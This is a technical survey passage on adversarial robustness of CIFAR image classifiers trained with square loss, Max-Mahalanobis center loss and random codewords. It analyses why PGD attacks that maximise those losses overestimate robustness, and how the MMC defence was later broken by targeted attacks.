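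Moving towards a single rival class is a shorter way to a wrong label than just lowering the true class's score, because the boundary with that rival is closer than the point where all ten classes tie. $L_2$ never singles out a rival, and $L_1$ does so only weakly because the recovered probabilities are small when used as logits. When the true class is at 0.5, one rival at 0.3 and the other eight at 0.025, $L_1$ weights the leading rival only 1.3 times as heavily as each of the others. Multiplying $\hat p$ by 10 before the softmax would raise that ratio to about 16.

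Reflecting the loss about the origin also removes the fault. Mianjy and Arora do this with a surrogate loss in their study of adversarial training of two-layer networks. The attack then maximises a lower bound on the classification error, and they prove that PGD converges for this objective. With two classes, the reflection turns $(1-m)^2$ into $-(1+m)^2$, which increases as the margin falls until the margin reaches −1, and its slope is steepest where overshoot is greatest. Since $(1+m)^2$ is the squared distance to the other class's code, maximising the reflected loss is the same as a targeted attack with square loss.

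### What PGD and AutoAttack found

Hu and colleagues' PGD figures for networks trained with square loss come from $L_1$. The table gives the percentage of test images that the networks still classified correctly.

| Network and loss | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, cross-entropy | 95.15 | 8.81 | 0.65 | 0 | 2.74 | 0 |
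| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, square | 95.04 | 30.53 | 6.64 | 0.86 | 4.10 | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, cross-entropy | 93.94 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, square | 95.02 | 37.47 | 23.16 | 7.88 | 5.37 | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 79.82 | 2.31 | under 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | under 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50, square | 78.91 | 13.76 | 4.63 | 1.21 | 3.67 | 0.16 |
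| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, cross-entropy | 77.89 | 0.83 | under 0.1 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet, square | 79.65 | 6.48 | 0.42 | under 0.1 | 2.73 | under 0.1 |

AutoAttack at 8/255 reduced all eight to zero.

PGD makes square loss look far more robust than it is. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the Wide ResNet trained with square loss still classified 23.16% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under PGD, or about 2,300 out of 10,000, while the cross-entropy version classified none correctly. Under AutoAttack, the square-loss network classified fewer than ten correctly. So nearly all the images that survived PGD had adversarial examples within the perturbation limit that PGD failed to find.

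At 2/255, square loss had a smaller lead under AutoAttack than under PGD. On the ResNet-18, it led by 21.7 percentage points under PGD and 1.4 under AutoAttack. Across all four pairs of networks, its lead ranged from 5.7 to 36.4 points under PGD and from 1.4 to 5.0 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Even for the ResNet-18, where it is smallest, the standard deviations over five runs were only 0.50 and 0.09 points.

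The near-zero figures are normal for networks that never trained on attacked images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a large comparison of image classifiers, AutoAttack pushed nearly all such models below 10% accuracy, so the paper uses a weaker combination of FGSM and PGD to tell models apart. Most conclusions about training methods were the same under both tests, but two training set-ups improved robustness only under the weaker one, and those improvements weren't statistically significant. A weak attack can reveal differences between models, but some of those differences may come from the attack itself.

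### Why PGD still missed so many images

Overshoot can't explain the 23.16%, because PGD was maximising $L_1$, which falls when the output overshoots. So PGD greatly overestimated robustness even after Hu and colleagues had replaced the bad objective with a sensible one.

The small scale of the recovered probabilities is a plausible cause, because it spreads the attack over all the wrong classes. Two of AutoAttack's four parts instead target one wrong class at a time, and one of these has an objective that doesn't depend on scale. Van den Beemt and colleagues use an attack called ScaledPGD, which divides the logits whenever the largest gap between them exceeds 20. This division would have no effect here, because the gaps are around 1 and the attacker needs to enlarge them.

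Gradient masking is another possibility. A network masks its gradients when they give an attacker little useful information even though adversarial examples exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats a very large gap between accuracy under FGSM and under AutoAttack as a sign of masking. Another sign is that PGD fails to reduce accuracy to 0% even when the attacker may change the image without limit. The Wide ResNet with square loss kept 7.88% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Running the same attack at much larger ε would be an easy way to check whether accuracy falls to zero.

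Hu and colleagues report only AutoAttack's combined figure, but the results of its separate parts would help distinguish these explanations. *Square Attack* (2019), which introduced the query-only part, describes a case where gradient masking made PGD ineffective but a single run of Square Attack brought robust accuracy close to zero. Masking would be the likelier cause here if Square Attack had broken most of the images that PGD missed and the gradient attacks had not, whereas the objective would be the likelier cause if the targeted gradient attack had broken them.

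The closest later test also found that PGD overestimates the robustness of a square-loss ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Van den Beemt and colleagues trained the network for a million steps with the Adam optimiser and no batch normalisation, then attacked it at ε = 0.06, about 15/255. Training produced a small, noisy gain in accuracy under PGD, but almost none remained under AutoAttack+. They attribute such gains to Adam's effective learning rate becoming too large. That explanation can't apply to the networks of Hu and colleagues, who used stochastic gradient descent. When van den Beemt and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with stochastic gradient descent and squared error, its accuracy under PGD did not rise.

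### Does a misleading loss help the defender?

Hu and colleagues point out that square loss works badly as an attack objective and add that this "may be an advantage in defending adversarial attacks". They kept the sentence in the conference version, *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers* (2022).

The advantage exists only against an attacker who uses the training loss. Anyone with white-box access can switch to $L_1$, a margin or any other function of the outputs by changing a few lines of code. The loss doesn't protect the network from attackers without white-box access either, because Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, and an attacker who builds adversarial examples on a different network can choose that network's loss. Although square loss made PGD less effective, almost no image survived AutoAttack at 4/255, which is consistent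 with this reasoning.

A larger distance between images and the decision boundary would be a real advantage, since it doesn't depend on the attack's objective. The remaining lead at 2/255 is some evidence that square loss increases this distance, and so is a test with random noise, which uses neither gradients nor an attack objective. Hu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.4 to images on a 0-to-1 scale. Square loss gave higher accuracy at every noise level, but the ResNet-18's lead was never more than 1.1 points. The Wide ResNets gained more, up to 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.9 on CIFAR-100. These gains fit a modest improvement in robustness much better than the large one that the PGD results suggested.

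A stronger attack could still shrink the lead that remains under AutoAttack. Van den Beemt and colleagues make the same point about some of the robustness their MNIST networks kept under AutoAttack+. They suggest formal verification, which can prove that a ball contains no misclassified input.

In *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*, Liu (2023) judged the robustness gains from square loss, including those of Hu and colleagues, unsatisfactory compared with the best methods on RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Liu still used square loss, but rescaled it and combined it with adversarial training.

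### A margin that theory guarantees but does not measure

Hu and colleagues also prove that square loss keeps the decision boundary away from the data. Their theorem concerns two classes of inputs on the unit sphere, separated by a distance of at least 2γ. The network has one very wide hidden layer of ReLU units and trains by gradient descent on square loss, with a penalty on the squared weights that becomes negligible as the number of training inputs $n$ grows. Then there is a constant $C>0$ such that every possible input from either class lies at least $C$ from the boundary, and the network makes no errors. This holds with probability at least

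$$1-\delta-C_1e^{-C_2n},$$

where widening the network can make δ as small as desired.

The proof has two steps. With enough training data, the network's output has the right sign and a size of at least 1/4 on every possible input. The output also can't change too quickly between nearby inputs:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le C_3\|x-x'\|^{\tau},\qquad 0<\tau\le1 .$$

The output is zero on the boundary, so an input whose output is at least 1/4 must be at least $(1/(4C_3))^{1/\tau}$ away from it. For example, if τ = 1 and $C_3 = 100$, the minimum distance is 0.0025.

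Hu and colleagues assume that the trained network's complexity stays bounded as $n$ grows, which limits how quickly its output changes. They don't derive this bound from square loss. Any loss that reached outputs of 1/4 under the same limit would give the same margin, so the theorem doesn't show that cross-entropy produces smaller margins. They claim only that they know of no similar guarantee for other losses.

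The theorem also measures distance in the Euclidean norm, while the image experiments use the maximum norm. A Euclidean margin of $C$ guarantees a maximum-norm margin of only $C/\sqrt d$ for inputs with $d$ coordinates, or about $C/55$ for a CIFAR image. (Hu and colleagues mistakenly multiply by $\sqrt d$ instead of dividing.) The theorem gives no value for $C$, so it does not rule out an attack that succeeds on every image at 2/255.

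*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) suggests that $C$ can be very small when inputs have many coordinates. It studies networks with one wide hidden layer in the "lazy" regime, where training barely moves the weights from their random starting values. This is also the regime in which theorists usually derive the kernel approximation that Hu and colleagues use. For inputs of length 1, Wang and colleagues prove that a single gradient step of length of order $1/\sqrt d$ is very likely to flip the prediction. The output is of order 1, but its gradient has length of order $\sqrt d$, so a short step can change the output enough to reverse its sign. The step follows the gradient of the output itself, so the attack doesn't use the training loss.

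The two theorems are compatible because Hu and colleagues keep $d$ fixed, so their constant can shrink as $d$ grows. For a CIFAR image, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 1.8% of the image's norm, but Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply at that size. It requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and a constant times $e^{d^{0.24}}$, and if that constant is 1, no width qualifies until $d$ reaches about three million. Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect appears at much smaller $d$. In trained two-layer networks, robust accuracy fell sharply at perturbations of about $1/\sqrt d$, and it rose when they let the weights move further from their starting values.

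The evidence for larger margins is most direct in two dimensions, where Hu and colleagues could draw the decision boundary instead of probing it with attacks. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 500 units on two interleaved spirals, with 100 training points per class. In almost all the examples they show, square loss with a weight penalty gave fewer test errors than cross-entropy with or without the penalty, and its boundary was further from the points on both sides.

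## The Max-Mahalanobis center loss and its re-evaluation

For Hu and colleagues, robustness was one possible benefit of square loss among several. Two years earlier, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, had proposed it as a defence in its own right. They give each class $k$ a fixed centre $\mu_k$ in the space of the network's output vectors, which they call features, and train the feature $z$ of each input with the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss:

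$$L_y=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2 .$$

The network predicts the class with the nearest centre. All centres have length 10 and are placed so that the largest inner product between any two is as small as possible. With K classes and at least K−1 feature dimensions, the centres form a simplex code scaled by 10. For ten classes, any two centres have inner product −100/9, so their squared distance is 100 + 100 + 22.2 = 222.2 and their distance is 14.9.

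The centres and the name come from *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2018). That method, MMLDA, applies softmax to the negative squared distances between a feature and the centres, and trains with cross-entropy. Softmax depends only on the differences between the squared distances, so a feature can lie far from its centre and still have a low loss. The MMC loss drops the softmax and pulls each feature towards its centre.

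### The density argument

Theorists had already shown that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an ordinary one. Pang and colleagues could not add images to CIFAR-10, so they tried to pack the features of the existing images more tightly. They define sample density as the number of training features in a thin shell between two loss values, $C$ and $C+\Delta C$, divided by the shell's volume. For the MMC loss the shell is a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around the centre, and their theorem gives a density proportional to

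$$\frac{N_k\,p_k(C)}{C^{(d-1)/2}},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training inputs in class $k$, $p_k$ the distribution of their losses and $d$ the dimension of the feature space. (The shell's thickness is $\Delta C/\sqrt{2C}$ and not $\Delta C$, so the exponent should be $(d-2)/2$. This doesn't affect the argument.) Features with a low loss are therefore crowded together near the centre.

Under cross-entropy, the corresponding density depends on how many inputs share both a label and a highest-scoring wrong class. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images and 1,000 classes, an average of 1,300 images per class but fewer than two per combination of label and wrong class. Cross-entropy also sets no target for the features, so training keeps pushing them outwards.

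The theory's weak point is the step from feature density to robustness. Clustering the training features tightly doesn't limit how far a small change to the input can move a feature. That distance depends on the network's slope around each image, whereas the loss only constrains the network's value at the image itself. Tramèr and colleagues regard most of the theory as unrelated to the defence and didn't need it to attack the network.

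### Four attack objectives

Pang and colleagues knew that an attack designed for cross-entropy might fail on their networks, so they wrote four objectives for attacking them. Each objective is a function of the feature, and the attack minimises that function. The class $t$ is a chosen wrong class, and $j$ is the wrong class with the highest score.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
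| PGD, a variant with momentum, and the query-only attack SPSA | $-L_y$ | $L_t$ |
| Carlini–Wagner | $L_j-L_y$ | $L_t-L_y$ |

Minimising $-L_y$ maximises the squared distance to the true centre, so the untargeted PGD attack was the default attack on square loss and was just as prone to overshoot.

The Carlini–Wagner objectives are free of it. In the difference of two squared distances, the terms $\|z\|^2$ cancel, and so do the squared lengths of the centres:

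$$L_t-L_y=z^\top(\mu_y-\mu_t).$$

This difference is linear in the feature, so its gradient with respect to $z$ is the constant vector $\mu_y-\mu_t$, which neither vanishes at a perfectly fitted input nor changes sign beyond the target. The difference is negative exactly when the feature is closer to $\mu_t$ than to $\mu_y$. Moving the feature in directions that do not affect the label leaves the difference unchanged. If the logits are negative squared distances, a negative untargeted difference means that the true class's logit is below the highest other logit, which *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes as the canonical criterion for a successful attack.

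The table gives the values for ten classes.

| Feature | Label | $L_y$ (PGD raises it) | $L_t$ (targeted PGD lowers it) | $L_t-L_y$ (Carlini–Wagner lowers it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_y$ | right | 0 | 111 | 111 |
| $2\mu_y$ | right | 50 | 272 | 222 |
| midpoint of $\mu_y$ and $\mu_t$ | tie | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| $\mu_t$ | wrong | 111 | 0 | −111 |

Doubling the feature scores better than the nearest boundary on $L_y$, and worse than the starting point on both of the others.

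Pang and colleagues deliberately left the length of the feature free, because they thought that fixing it, as some face recognition losses do, might reduce the network's capacity. They point out that $\|z-\mu_y\|^2$ is at least $(\|z\|-10)^2$, so training still discourages lengths far from 10. The same inequality means that an attacker who maximises $L_y$ can reach a high loss without changing the predicted class, since a feature of length 20 has a loss of at least 50 whichever way it points.

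They also recommend $-L_y$ for lowering the confidence in the true label and the differences for causing a wrong label. They overlook overshoot in the first case, where moving from $\mu_y$ to $2\mu_y$ doubles the true class's lead. The second recommendation is right, but they didn't follow it in their PGD tests, even though those tests counted wrong labels.

### The original results

A ResNet-32 trained with the MMC loss classified 92.7% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.9% when trained with cross-entropy. The next table shows the accuracy that remained after 50 steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255 and several random restarts. None of these networks trained on attacked images. The attacks on the first two networks in the table used the cross-entropy loss.

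| Training | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.6 | at most 1 | 2.6 | at most 1 |
| MMLDA | 9.7 | at most 1 | 5.5 | at most 1 |
| MMC, random centres | 18.4 | 20.9 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| MMC | 24.8 | 26.6 | 17.5 | 13.4 |

The version with random centres tests the density argument because its features cluster just as tightly around centres that are less well separated. Pang and colleagues concluded that density alone gives much of the robustness and that well-separated centres add to it.

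The table already contains a sign that the untargeted attack failed on images where a successful attack existed. At 16/255, it left 17.5% of the images correctly classified, while the targeted attack left 13.4%. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted attack must have missed at least 4.1% of the images. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%, so it missed at least 6.8%. Overshoot would produce this pattern, but it can't be the only cause of such patterns, because the targeted attacks also did better on the two networks attacked with cross-entropy.

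To check their figures, Pang and colleagues ran PGD for 100 and 200 steps and found that accuracy had converged by 50. They also ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby inputs and so can work against a defence that only obscures the gradient. Ten steps of untargeted SPSA left 57% accuracy with 128 samples per estimate, 41% with 4,096 and 37% with 8,192, approaching the 36.0% left by ten steps of PGD. They took this convergence as evidence of genuine robustness.

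But both checks still maximised $L_y$. Taking more steps finds a higher value of $L_y$, and SPSA follows an estimate of its gradient. The close match between SPSA and PGD is good evidence that the network's gradients were accurate, but not that following them leads to a wrong label.

Carlini–Wagner, the only attack to use the differences, was scored by the average length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. On a 0-to-1 brightness scale, this was 0.17 in Euclidean distance for the MMC network and 0.07 for the cross-entropy network. The defence seemed to push the boundary back, but not very far. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR image by 8/255 has a length of 1.74, ten times the average that Carlini–Wagner needed. The comparison isn't exact, because a short perturbation can still change a few coordinates by more than 8/255, but one of length 0.17 can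 change at most 29 by that much. It would be surprising if a quarter of the images had no adversarial example in the larger ball.

The network was also more accurate under random noise, which involves no attack objective. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, it classified 69.3% of the images correctly, compared with 52.0% for the network trained with cross-entropy.

### From 24% to under 0.5%

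Tramèr and colleagues evaluated the MMC loss as one of thirteen defences. Whenever a defence changes the training loss, they first hypothesise that standard attacks on cross-entropy no longer suit the network. They found that the largest logit was near 0 and the rest were near −200, which is far more extreme than in an ordinary classifier.

These values match the geometry if the logits are negative *squared* distances. A feature at its centre would have logits of 0 and −222, and one at $0.9\mu_y$ would have −1 and −201. Tramèr and colleagues write the formula without the square, but unsquared distances would give logits of 0 and −14.9 for a feature at its centre.

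Such gaps make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as they did for defensive distillation, so Tramèr and colleagues applied the same remedy, dividing the logits by a large constant. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. Because dividing the logits doesn't change any predicted label, they took the drop as a sign that the earlier attack had been working badly, and they looked for an objective closer to what the classifier does.

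The classifier picks the class whose centre is nearest to the feature $z$. The re-evaluation therefore used an attack that moves $z$ towards a wrong centre $\mu_t$ by minimising $\|z-\mu_t\|^2$, and repeated it for each wrong class. At ε = 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded down, accuracy fell to under 0.5%.

### Why moving towards a wrong centre works

The formula for the difference of squared distances can be rearranged to give

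$$L_t=L_y+z^\top(\mu_y-\mu_t).$$

An attack that lowers $L_t$ therefore lowers the sum of $L_y$, which untargeted PGD raises, and the true class's lead over class $t$. $L_y$ can still rise during the attack, as it does on the way from $\mu_y$ to $\mu_t$, as long as the lead falls by more. Overshoot increases both terms, so the attack avoids it. At a perfectly fitted input the gradient of $L_y$ is zero, so the first step is the same as for the linear objective.

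A low enough value of $L_t$ guarantees that the attack succeeds, but no value of $L_y$ does. The centres are 14.9 apart, so by the triangle inequality a feature within 7.45 of $\mu_t$ is closer to $\mu_t$ than to any other centre. This corresponds to $L_t$ below 27.8, where the classifier must choose the wrong label $t$.

With two classes and one output, the objective is fully consistent. Suppose the centres are +10 for the true class and −10 for the other. A continuous network maps the perturbation ball to an interval of outputs. If the original input is classified correctly and the ball contains a misclassified input, this interval contains both positive and negative numbers. The output closest to −10 is then either −10 itself or the lower end of the interval. Both are negative, so exact minimisation always finds a misclassified input.

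With more classes, there is a gap in the guarantee. Suppose the attacker controls one number $s$ between −1 and 1, which moves the feature from $\mu_y$ by $8s$ towards $\mu_t$ and by $16s$ in a direction at right angles to all the centres. At $s=1$ the feature has passed the midpoint, 7.45 away, and the label is wrong. But the squared distance to $\mu_t$ is

$$(14.9-8s)^2+(16s)^2,$$

which is 304 at $s=1$ and only 178 at its minimum, near $s=0.37$. An exact minimiser stops there, with the label still right, because any further sideways movement costs more than the forward movement gains. Maximising $L_y$ errs by rewarding movement that doesn't affect the label, and minimising $L_t$ can err by penalising it.

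The linear objective does not depend on the sideways movement. In this example $L_t-L_y$ is $111-119s$, which reaches its minimum of −8 at $s=1$. Since $L_t-L_y$ is a difference between two class scores, the guarantee that Robey and colleagues proved applies to it, provided the attacker minimises it exactly for every wrong class. The squared distance to each wrong centre lacks that guarantee, but on the MMC network, attacks using it missed almost nothing that a better objective could have found.

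Tramèr and colleagues remark of another defence that a good targeted objective is sometimes easier to write down than a good untargeted one. This is clearly true of squared distance, because moving an input's features away from the right centre may not change the label, but moving them all the way to a wrong centre does.

### Was the original evaluation adaptive?

An adaptive attack is designed for the defence it is used against. Pang and colleagues write that they used adaptive versions of existing attacks on every MMC network, and they list the attacks' objectives. Tramèr and colleagues, however, write that the defence "does not perform an analysis of robustness to adaptive attacks", and describe the attacks in the original evaluation as PGD on cross-entropy.

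The instructions for the released code, *Max Mahalanobis Training*, suggest how this disagreement arose. The attacks run on the CleverHans library, whose loss function is softmax cross-entropy. To make them adaptive, the user has to replace that loss by hand in a CleverHans file. Without this edit, the attacks use cross-entropy. Because the edit is to the library, the published commands are the same either way and don't show which loss produced the published figures.

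The instructions' one example of a replacement is minus the true class's logit. When the logits are negative squared distances, this equals the squared distance to the true centre, so for untargeted PGD the suggested adaptive attack is the default attack on square loss. Pang and colleagues did adapt the objective to their defence, but for untargeted PGD they matched it to the training loss rather than to the rule that picks the label.

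Tramèr and colleagues list this defence under their lessons on choosing a suitable objective and on optimising it well, but not among their five examples of inconsistent objectives. The omission fits their belief that the original attack used cross-entropy, where the obvious problem was a vanishing gradient. If Pang and colleagues ran the attacks they describe, the untargeted one is another example of an inconsistent objective.

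### What caused the drop

The better objective cannot explain the whole fall in accuracy from about 25% to under 0.5%, because Pang and colleagues had already used the same objective. Their targeted PGD minimised $L_t$, the squared distance to one wrong centre, and left 26.6% accuracy, slightly more than untargeted PGD on $L_y$ did.

Trying every class is the most visible difference between that attack and the one that succeeded, and it could account for most of the gap. The network classified 92.7% of images correctly, and 28.7% of those survived an attack on one target. If attacks on different targets failed independently, trying five targets would reduce accuracy to about 0.2%. But an image far from one boundary is often far from the others, so trying nine targets is less effective than making nine independent attempts. Against a codeword defence in the same study, trying every class,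 adding restarts and checking the label after each step together reduced accuracy from under 20% to under 5%.

More steps probably matter less. Going from 10 steps to 50 cut accuracy under the targeted attack from 48.7% to 26.6%, but Pang and colleagues saw little change beyond 50. Tramèr and colleagues don't give the number of steps or restarts for their final attack, so these could still explain some of the improvement, as could differences between the two implementations of PGD.

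The fall from 24% to 18% comes closest to measuring the effect of the objective alone, though its meaning depends on which attack produced the 24%. Dividing the logits by a constant can't change the direction of a step on squared distance, so the attack that reached 18% must have used a scale-sensitive objective such as cross-entropy. The 24% is harder to explain as the result of cross-entropy on the undivided logits. With gaps of about 200 logits, the cross-entropy gradient would round to zero, and PGD would leave most images at their random starting points. The network kept 69.3% accuracy under random noise nearly three times as strong as those starts, so an attack stuck there should have left accuracy far above 24%.

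The 24% may be the published 24.8%, which came from untargeted PGD on squared distance. If so, replacing square loss with rescaled cross-entropy accounts for about six or seven points, without any targeting of individual classes. The remaining 18 points would be the combined effect of the new objective, the nine targets and whatever else changed.

Running untargeted PGD on $L_j-L_y$ with the original 50 steps and the same restarts would separate these causes, because only the objective would change. Tramèr and colleagues leave a similar experiment as an exercise for the reader, asking whether PGD on the Carlini–Wagner margin could bring the accuracy towards 0%. Recording the length of the feature at the end of each failed run on $L_y$ would also help, since overshoot would leave many features much longer than 10 and still pointing towards the correct centre.

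## Networks trained to match codewords

Pang and colleagues placed their class targets as far apart as possible. Two other defences that train with square loss draw the targets at random and give them far more coordinates than there are classes. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so the classes stay well separated. But the extra outputs also give an attack that maximises square loss more ways to raise the loss without changing the predicted label.

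### Random codewords and tanh outputs

In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) draw one codeword for each class before training. Each codeword has 128 coordinates, each drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. The last layer of the network applies tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, and training minimises the squared error between the outputs and the correct class's codeword. The network predicts the class with the nearest codeword. Codewords with 64, 256 or 1,024 coordinates gave similar results.

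Two comparison networks use the same DenseNet architecture with one-hot codes. Both end in a softmax, but one minimises cross-entropy and the other square loss. All three networks classified about 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Saito and Roy took their attacks from the CleverHans library, but replaced its default cross-entropy with squared error when attacking the two networks trained with squared error. They considered this necessary for a fair white-box test. Their untargeted gradient attacks on the codeword network therefore maximised the distance to the right codeword, which is the default attack on square loss. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that each network still classified correctly at ε = 0.1 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale, about three times the usual 8/255.

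| Attack | Steps × step size | Cross-entropy | Softmax, square loss | Codewords, square loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 × 0.1 | 19.3 | 66.6 | 60.4 |
| Basic iterative method (BIM) | 10 × 0.05 | 4.2 | 24.0 | 39.0 |
| Momentum method | 10 × 0.06 | 4.1 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| PGD | 40 × 0.01 | 4.1 | 60.8 | 83.9 |

BIM is PGD without the random start, and the momentum method adds a running sum of earlier gradients to each step. Against the cross-entropy network, the attacks rank as expected, with the one-step attack leaving 19.3% accuracy and every multi-step attack leaving about 4%. Against the codeword network, PGD reduces accuracy the least, even though it takes the most steps.

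### Signs of a failed attack

All four attacks search the same ball, so any misclassified input that one finds is also in the others' search space. BIM left 39.0% of the images correctly classified and PGD left 83.9%, so PGD missed an existing adversarial example for at least 44.9% of the images. The network's ideal robust accuracy at this ε is at most 39.0%.

The codeword network's CIFAR-10 results contain three more contradictions of this kind.

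| Sign | Why the attack must have missed something | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker attack does better with a smaller ε | The larger ball contains the smaller one | FGSM at ε = 0.05 leaves 69.9%, PGD at ε = 0.1 leaves 83.9% |
| A targeted attack beats the untargeted one | Any chosen wrong label is also a wrong label | Targeted PGD gets its chosen label on 46.7% of images, untargeted PGD gets any wrong label on 16.1% |
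| An attack with no size limit leaves many images correct | The attacker could replace the image with one from another class | The original Carlini–Wagner attack leaves about 58% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the second of these contradictions is even larger. At ε = 0.1, untargeted PGD left 80.2% of the images correctly classified, while targeted PGD made the network give 83.4% of them a randomly chosen wrong label. The untargeted attack must therefore have failed on at least 63.6% of the images where the targeted attack succeeded, counted as a share of all images. BIM reduced accuracy to 8.9%.

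Other signs only raise suspicion. Tramèr and colleagues noticed two in the published results of a defence that trains several networks to disagree with each other. The defence appeared slightly more robust than a state-of-the-art adversarially trained network, which is unlikely for a method that doesn't train on attacked images. BIM also tended to beat PGD, although the two attacks differed only in their starting points. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early, since each took only ten small steps.

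Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy of that defence from 48% to 26%. With 250 steps it fell to 10%, and with three repetitions to 7%. For the remaining images, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original eventually brought accuracy to zero. The objective was not at fault in that case. Contradictory results show that an attack has missed something, but finding out why takes further tests.

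### Step size or objective

The difference in step size may explain the codeword network's results. BIM's steps are five times as long as PGD's, although both attacks can cross the whole ball. PGD therefore searches more finely, which normally finds a better value of the objective.

Targeted attacks on the codeword network, which minimise the distance to a wrong codeword, succeeded on 23.0% of the images with BIM and 46.7% with PGD, the finer search. Untargeted attacks were less effective with the finer search, causing errors on 61.0% of the images with BIM but only 16.1% with PGD. This would be expected if the highest values of the untargeted objective often belong to correctly classified inputs, because a better optimiser finds those inputs more reliably.

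But the network with a softmax and square loss shows a similar reversal. Its error rate fell from 76.0% under untargeted BIM to 39.2% under PGD, even though a softmax makes overshoot impossible. Small steps or the random start must therefore also weaken the attack for some reason other than overshoot. One possible reason is that square loss has a very small gradient when the softmax is confident.

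Comparing targeted with untargeted PGD removes most of these complications, because both attacks take 40 steps of size 0.01 and use squared error. The targeted attack moves the output towards a wrong target, while the untargeted attack moves it away from the right one.

| Network | Errors under untargeted PGD | Chosen wrong label under targeted PGD | Images the untargeted attack missed |
|---|---|---|---|
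| Softmax, square loss | 39.2% | 44.1% | at least 4.9% |
| Codewords, square loss | 16.1% | 46.7% | at least 30.6% |

The targeted attack succeeds about equally often on both networks. The untargeted attack, which moves the output away from the right target, does much worse on the codeword network. The likely causes are overshoot and movement in directions that don't affect the label, both of which the codeword network allows. Saito and Roy don't report where the outputs ended up, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

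The softmax network also shows that most of the apparent robustness doesn't need codewords. Under untargeted PGD, switching from cross-entropy to square loss raised accuracy from 4.1% to 60.8%, and adding codewords and tanh raised it to 83.9%, so the change of loss accounts for 57 of the 80 points gained. Under BIM, which gives the tightest bound in the table, the codeword network is still more accurate than the softmax network, at 39.0% compared with 24.0%. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the softmax network is more accurate, at 17.6% compared with 8.9%.

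### How far tanh lets an output overshoot

Tanh limits overshoot because it keeps every output between −1 and 1. If the codewords consisted only of −1s and 1s, overshoot would be impossible. It is still possible when the coordinates are uniformly random, because an output can go past a coordinate that lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose one coordinate of the codeword is 0.3 and the network outputs 0.35. The gradient of the squared error points towards 1, where the squared error for this coordinate would be 0.49, compared with 1.69 at −1. The loss is therefore highest at −1, on the useful side, but the gradient points to the other side, as it did in the two-coordinate example with limited brightness.

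The squared distance between a coordinate and the nearer limit averages 1/3, so if all 128 outputs moved to the limits on their own side, the square loss would be about 128/3, or 43. Two random codewords have an average squared distance of about 85, so the loss at the midpoint between them is about 21. Overshoot alone can therefore produce about twice the loss of a typical point on the boundary. It also makes the classifier more certain, because the squared distance to another codeword exceeds the squared distance to the right one by about 85 at the target and 128 after the overshoot.

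Unlike with linear outputs, a very high loss indicates a wrong label. The output farthest from a codeword has every coordinate at the opposite limit and a loss of about 299. Its average squared distance to the other codewords is 171, so the classifier picks one of them instead. An attacker who could move all the outputs freely would therefore succeed by maximising square loss. An imperceptible perturbation can't move them that freely, and the attack may stop at an output that overshoots the codeword.

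Tanh doesn't stop an attack that maximises square loss from moving the outputs in directions that can't change the label. The differences between ten codewords span at most nine dimensions, so at least 119 of the 128 output dimensions have no effect on the label. Training pushes the outputs towards their targets in these dimensions too, but any remaining error there contributes to the gradient of the loss.

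Saturation can make overshoot hard to reverse. The gradient of the squared error contains the factor $1-o^2$, which is the derivative of tanh for an output $o$. This factor is 0.88 at an output of 0.35, 0.02 at 0.99 and 0.0002 at 0.9999. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 9, and the gradient for that output becomes zero. Once the attack has pushed an output that far, the output stops influencing the next steps, although moving it back would help to change the label.

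Saturation is less likely to matter at the start of the attack. Only about one target in ten lies beyond ±0.9, and an output near any other target still has a derivative of at least 0.19. Saturation can help explain why a run fails to recover from overshoot, but not why it overshoots.

### A Carlini–Wagner attack for codewords

The Carlini–Wagner attack failed on the codeword network because it can reach its goal without changing the label. Its targeted version looks for a small perturbation that makes output $t$ larger than every other output. In an ordinary classifier, this means the network predicts class $t$. But the codeword network has 128 outputs for ten classes, and output 3 has no special connection with class 3.

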